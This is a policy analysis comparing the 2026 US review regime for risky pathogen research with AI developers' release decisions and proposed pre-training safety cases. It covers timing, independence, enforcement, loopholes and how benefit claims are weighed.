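Research that only might produce such an outcome goes to a single review body of officials and outside specialists, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. Its main task is to confirm that the project does not fall under the ban. The 2017 panel asked whether benefits justified risks, whereas the new body mostly decides which category a project belongs to. Under a footnote to the definition, reviewers should still weigh a project's contribution to medical products against its possible harm to society.

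In 2018 the panel approved two projects on how bird flu spreads between mammals, and work of that kind would presumably now fall under the ban. Between the approval and the ban, the government changed how much risk it would accept, but nobody measured the benefits or confirmed an outbreak caused by such research. Project review therefore does not reliably give the same answer twice, since the answer depends on who sets the limit.

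The new system is not fully running yet, as agencies have until October 18 to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news feature, the 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told the feature's reporters that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, is more enthusiastic and welcomes the separate review of unclear cases, because no list can anticipate everything biologists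 might do.

### How AI decisions compare

The 2026 policy mostly does not restrict AI. Purely computational research is exempt, even if it designs new pathogens, unless it involves a foreign country or organization on a list of concern. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the result. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group to monitor biological research that uses AI instead of banning funds for it.

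The closest existing practice to project review in AI is a company's own release decision. Under its safety framework, a developer tests a finished model against thresholds of dangerous ability, then decides what safeguards the model needs. Anthropic, for example, judges whether its models could help someone develop a biological weapon.

Some proposals would go further and require a safety case before training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer would have to show that the planned model's risks would stay below a stated limit.

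| | Pathogen project review | AI release decision | Safety case before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers judge | One experiment in a named laboratory | One model with many uses | A model whose abilities are uncertain |
| Timing | Before funding, and again if risks change | After training | Before training |
| Who decides | The funding agency, advised by a government panel | The developer | A regulator, if the law gives it the power |
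| What people can undo | They can stop a project but not recall an escaped virus | They can withdraw a hosted model but not downloaded copies | They can cancel or change the training run |
| How benefits count | Applicants describe them and reviewers weigh them | Danger thresholds largely ignore them | A limit on risk alone would ignore them |

**What reviewers judge.** A flu experiment has one main purpose, so a panel can ask whether another method would serve that purpose equally well. A general AI model has thousands of uses, and its total benefit could hide a harmful capability. Suppose a model saves 10,000 lives a year. Its unrestricted answers about dangerous viruses account for 50 of those lives but cause 80 expected deaths. Reviewers judging the whole model would easily approve it, but reviewers judging only the virus answers would reject them. If the developer gave those answers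 only to vetted laboratories, they might still save 40 lives and cause five expected deaths, a net gain of 35 lives instead of a net loss of 30. So reviewers would do better to judge a specific capability together with the rules for access to it.

Reviewing an experiment in advance works because biologists can often predict roughly what it will do. AI developers are less able to predict a model's abilities before training, and the forecasters who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030 were wrong by at least five years. Reviewing a model after training avoids this problem but may be slow. Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, and at that rate about six would come out during a 90-day review.

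Under the 2026 policy, if a project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. AI regulators could adapt this rule. A developer could test a model at fixed points during training, and pause and report if it passed a danger threshold.

**Independence.** The 2017 panel belonged to the same department as the agency it advised. The new body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Neither is fully independent, but both are more independent than a system in which the company selling a model chooses the tests and makes the decision. Companies may also adjust their safeguards in response to a rival's release, as OpenAI's 2025 framework allows, whereas none of the eight pathogen criteria allows a laboratory to take more risk because another already has.

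Like an escaped virus or a published method, a downloaded model can't be recalled. The argument for review in advance is therefore strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights.

### Whether to copy the template

Pathogen review is worth copying mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to take the risk. Reviewers also consider whether a safer method would suffice, which AI danger thresholds leave out. A developer might have to show, for example, why the public needs unrestricted answers when vetted laboratories could have them instead. Showing this takes much less information than estimating all of a model's benefits.

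Pathogen review relies on federal funding for enforcement. An institution that breaks the 2026 rules can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, and states that stopping all such research would require new legislation. Private investors pay for most leading AI models, so withholding grants would have little effect on their developers. AI regulators would need a licensing law or some other source of authority.

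Pathogen reviewers also have not solved the problem of comparing benefits with harms, even for a few similar experiments. A panel judging a general AI model would face the same problem on a much larger scale. A broad definition can also subject valuable work to restrictions, as the suspended tuberculosis projects may show.

Copying the whole system for every new model therefore looks unwise. Outside review makes more sense for a few narrow decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that has crossed a danger threshold or removing its biological safeguards for the general public.

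### How applicants can avoid or influence review

The easiest way for a project to avoid an unfavorable review is to fall outside the definition of research that needs one. The 2017 framework excluded pathogens found in nature, however dangerous, as well as disease surveillance and vaccine production. Gryphon had estimated that altering a seasonal flu strain to escape people's immunity could raise risk 20- to 30-fold, but reviewers might not have considered seasonal flu deadly enough to qualify. The 2026 list narrows that gap by explicitly including escape from immunity.

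GAO criticized the 2017 framework for giving no standard for "reasonably anticipated", so agencies could interpret the phrase differently. Under the new policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no number. Experts could disagree about whether a 1% chance is trivial. A researcher could also do the design work on a computer, which the policy does not cover, and leave the laboratory work to a privately funded group.

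AI developers could use similar methods. A company might describe a powerful model as a small update to one it has already assessed, or get approval for a general model and then train it further in biology. Basing the requirement for review on test results instead of the developer's description would help, if regulators set the testing conditions.

Applicants also supply much of the evidence about their own projects. Under the US government's policy, the lead researcher is the first to decide whether a project might be dangerous. If it might be, the researcher and a committee set up by the same institution write the risk-benefit assessment that the review body will use. Committee members must not have conflicts of interest, but their institution still gains if the project gets funding.

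The funding agency examines each researcher's declaration, false declarations can bring penalties, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not dangerous. Even if the body audited the full 25%, it would miss three out of four false declarations, and catching those would depend on the agency.

These checks do little about exaggerated benefits, because a hopeful prediction is not a false statement. Reviewers could ask a specialist with no stake in the project to write the case for a safer alternative. They could also require applicants to predict a measurable benefit, such as how many months sooner a vaccine would be ready, and to publish the actual result when the project ends. The same requirement would suit an AI company that justifies a release by promising faster drug discovery.
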